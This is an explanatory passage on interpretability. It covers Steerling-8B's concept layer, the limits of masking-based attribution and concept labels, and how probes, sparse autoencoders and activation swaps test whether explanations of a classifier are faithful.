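Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters and learned to write by filling in masked text, so a masked word is a familiar input. Its developers also required it to work with human-readable concepts. They built a system called Atlas, which took 44 million short passages, extracted a library of more than 33,000 concepts, and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. A special layer splits the model's internal representation into these concepts and a remainder, and the output is a plain sum:

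output score = contribution of each concept + remainder

If "disappointment" contributes 2.0 to the score for the answer "negative", switching that concept off lowers the score by exactly 2.0. Agreement is therefore perfect (ξ = 0) for concepts in this layer. But the layer sits at the end of a large neural network that is as opaque as any other. The sum doesn't explain why the network found disappointment in the review, just as a select-then-predict system doesn't explain its choice of words. The developers explicitly do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

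For input words, the attribution is the change in output when a mask replaces one word. This solves the problem of unfamiliar gaps but not redundancy. Suppose the model responded to "awful" and "terrible" like the invented classifier. Masking either word alone would lower the log-odds by 0.95, so adding the two effects would predict a drop of 1.90 for masking both. The actual drop would be 4.30. The attribution gives the correct effect for each word but not for the pair, so whether it counts as faithful depends on which changes the definition of faithfulness includes.

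A concept's name can also be misleading. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an internal variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation would report the variable's contribution to the output correctly, but the label would leave out gender. They therefore also require that the names describe the variables accurately and that the named concepts account for a large enough share of the output.

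The drawbacks they report are modest. The concept layer takes up 4 per cent of the parameters, and they calculate that this would fall below 1 per cent in the largest current models. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance, because the amount of training differs too.

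A better comparison used models trained with and without the concept layer, across about a thousandfold range of computation. The layer reduced efficiency slightly, and the loss did not grow with scale. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately, and more of their output passed through the concepts rather than the remainder. These measures don't test whether a short list of words explains a label.

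Another drawback is that the training data must be labelled, and the quality of the labels limits what the concept names can mean. When the developers checked Atlas, they counted a label as successful if it scored at least 2 out of 5 for relevance, which requires only that the concept be minimally present in the passage. They chose this low threshold to miss as few concepts as possible.

### What internal activations could add

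Most classifiers in use were not trained this way, but someone with access to the network can still study its activations. This could show what queries don't, such as whether a classifier adds up the evidence from "awful" and "terrible" or stops at the first. In a select-then-predict system, an analyst could look for signs that the selector had responded to "Iran" before it selected "disappointed".

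Such findings need faithfulness tests too. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. Madsen and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. Probes have even achieved high accuracy on randomised representations. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, produce a different set of features when retrained with a new random seed. Versions with random components have also matched fully trained ones on some standard tests.

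As with Steerling-8B, an internal account should predict the effect of changing the activations, and the changed activations should be ones the network could normally produce. For the Iran review, an analyst could replace the activations that seem to represent "Iran" with those from the same review about Hawaii, then check whether the selector still chooses "disappointed" and the label stays negative. If neither changes, the analyst may have found information the network doesn't use, or the network may have another way to reach the same decision.
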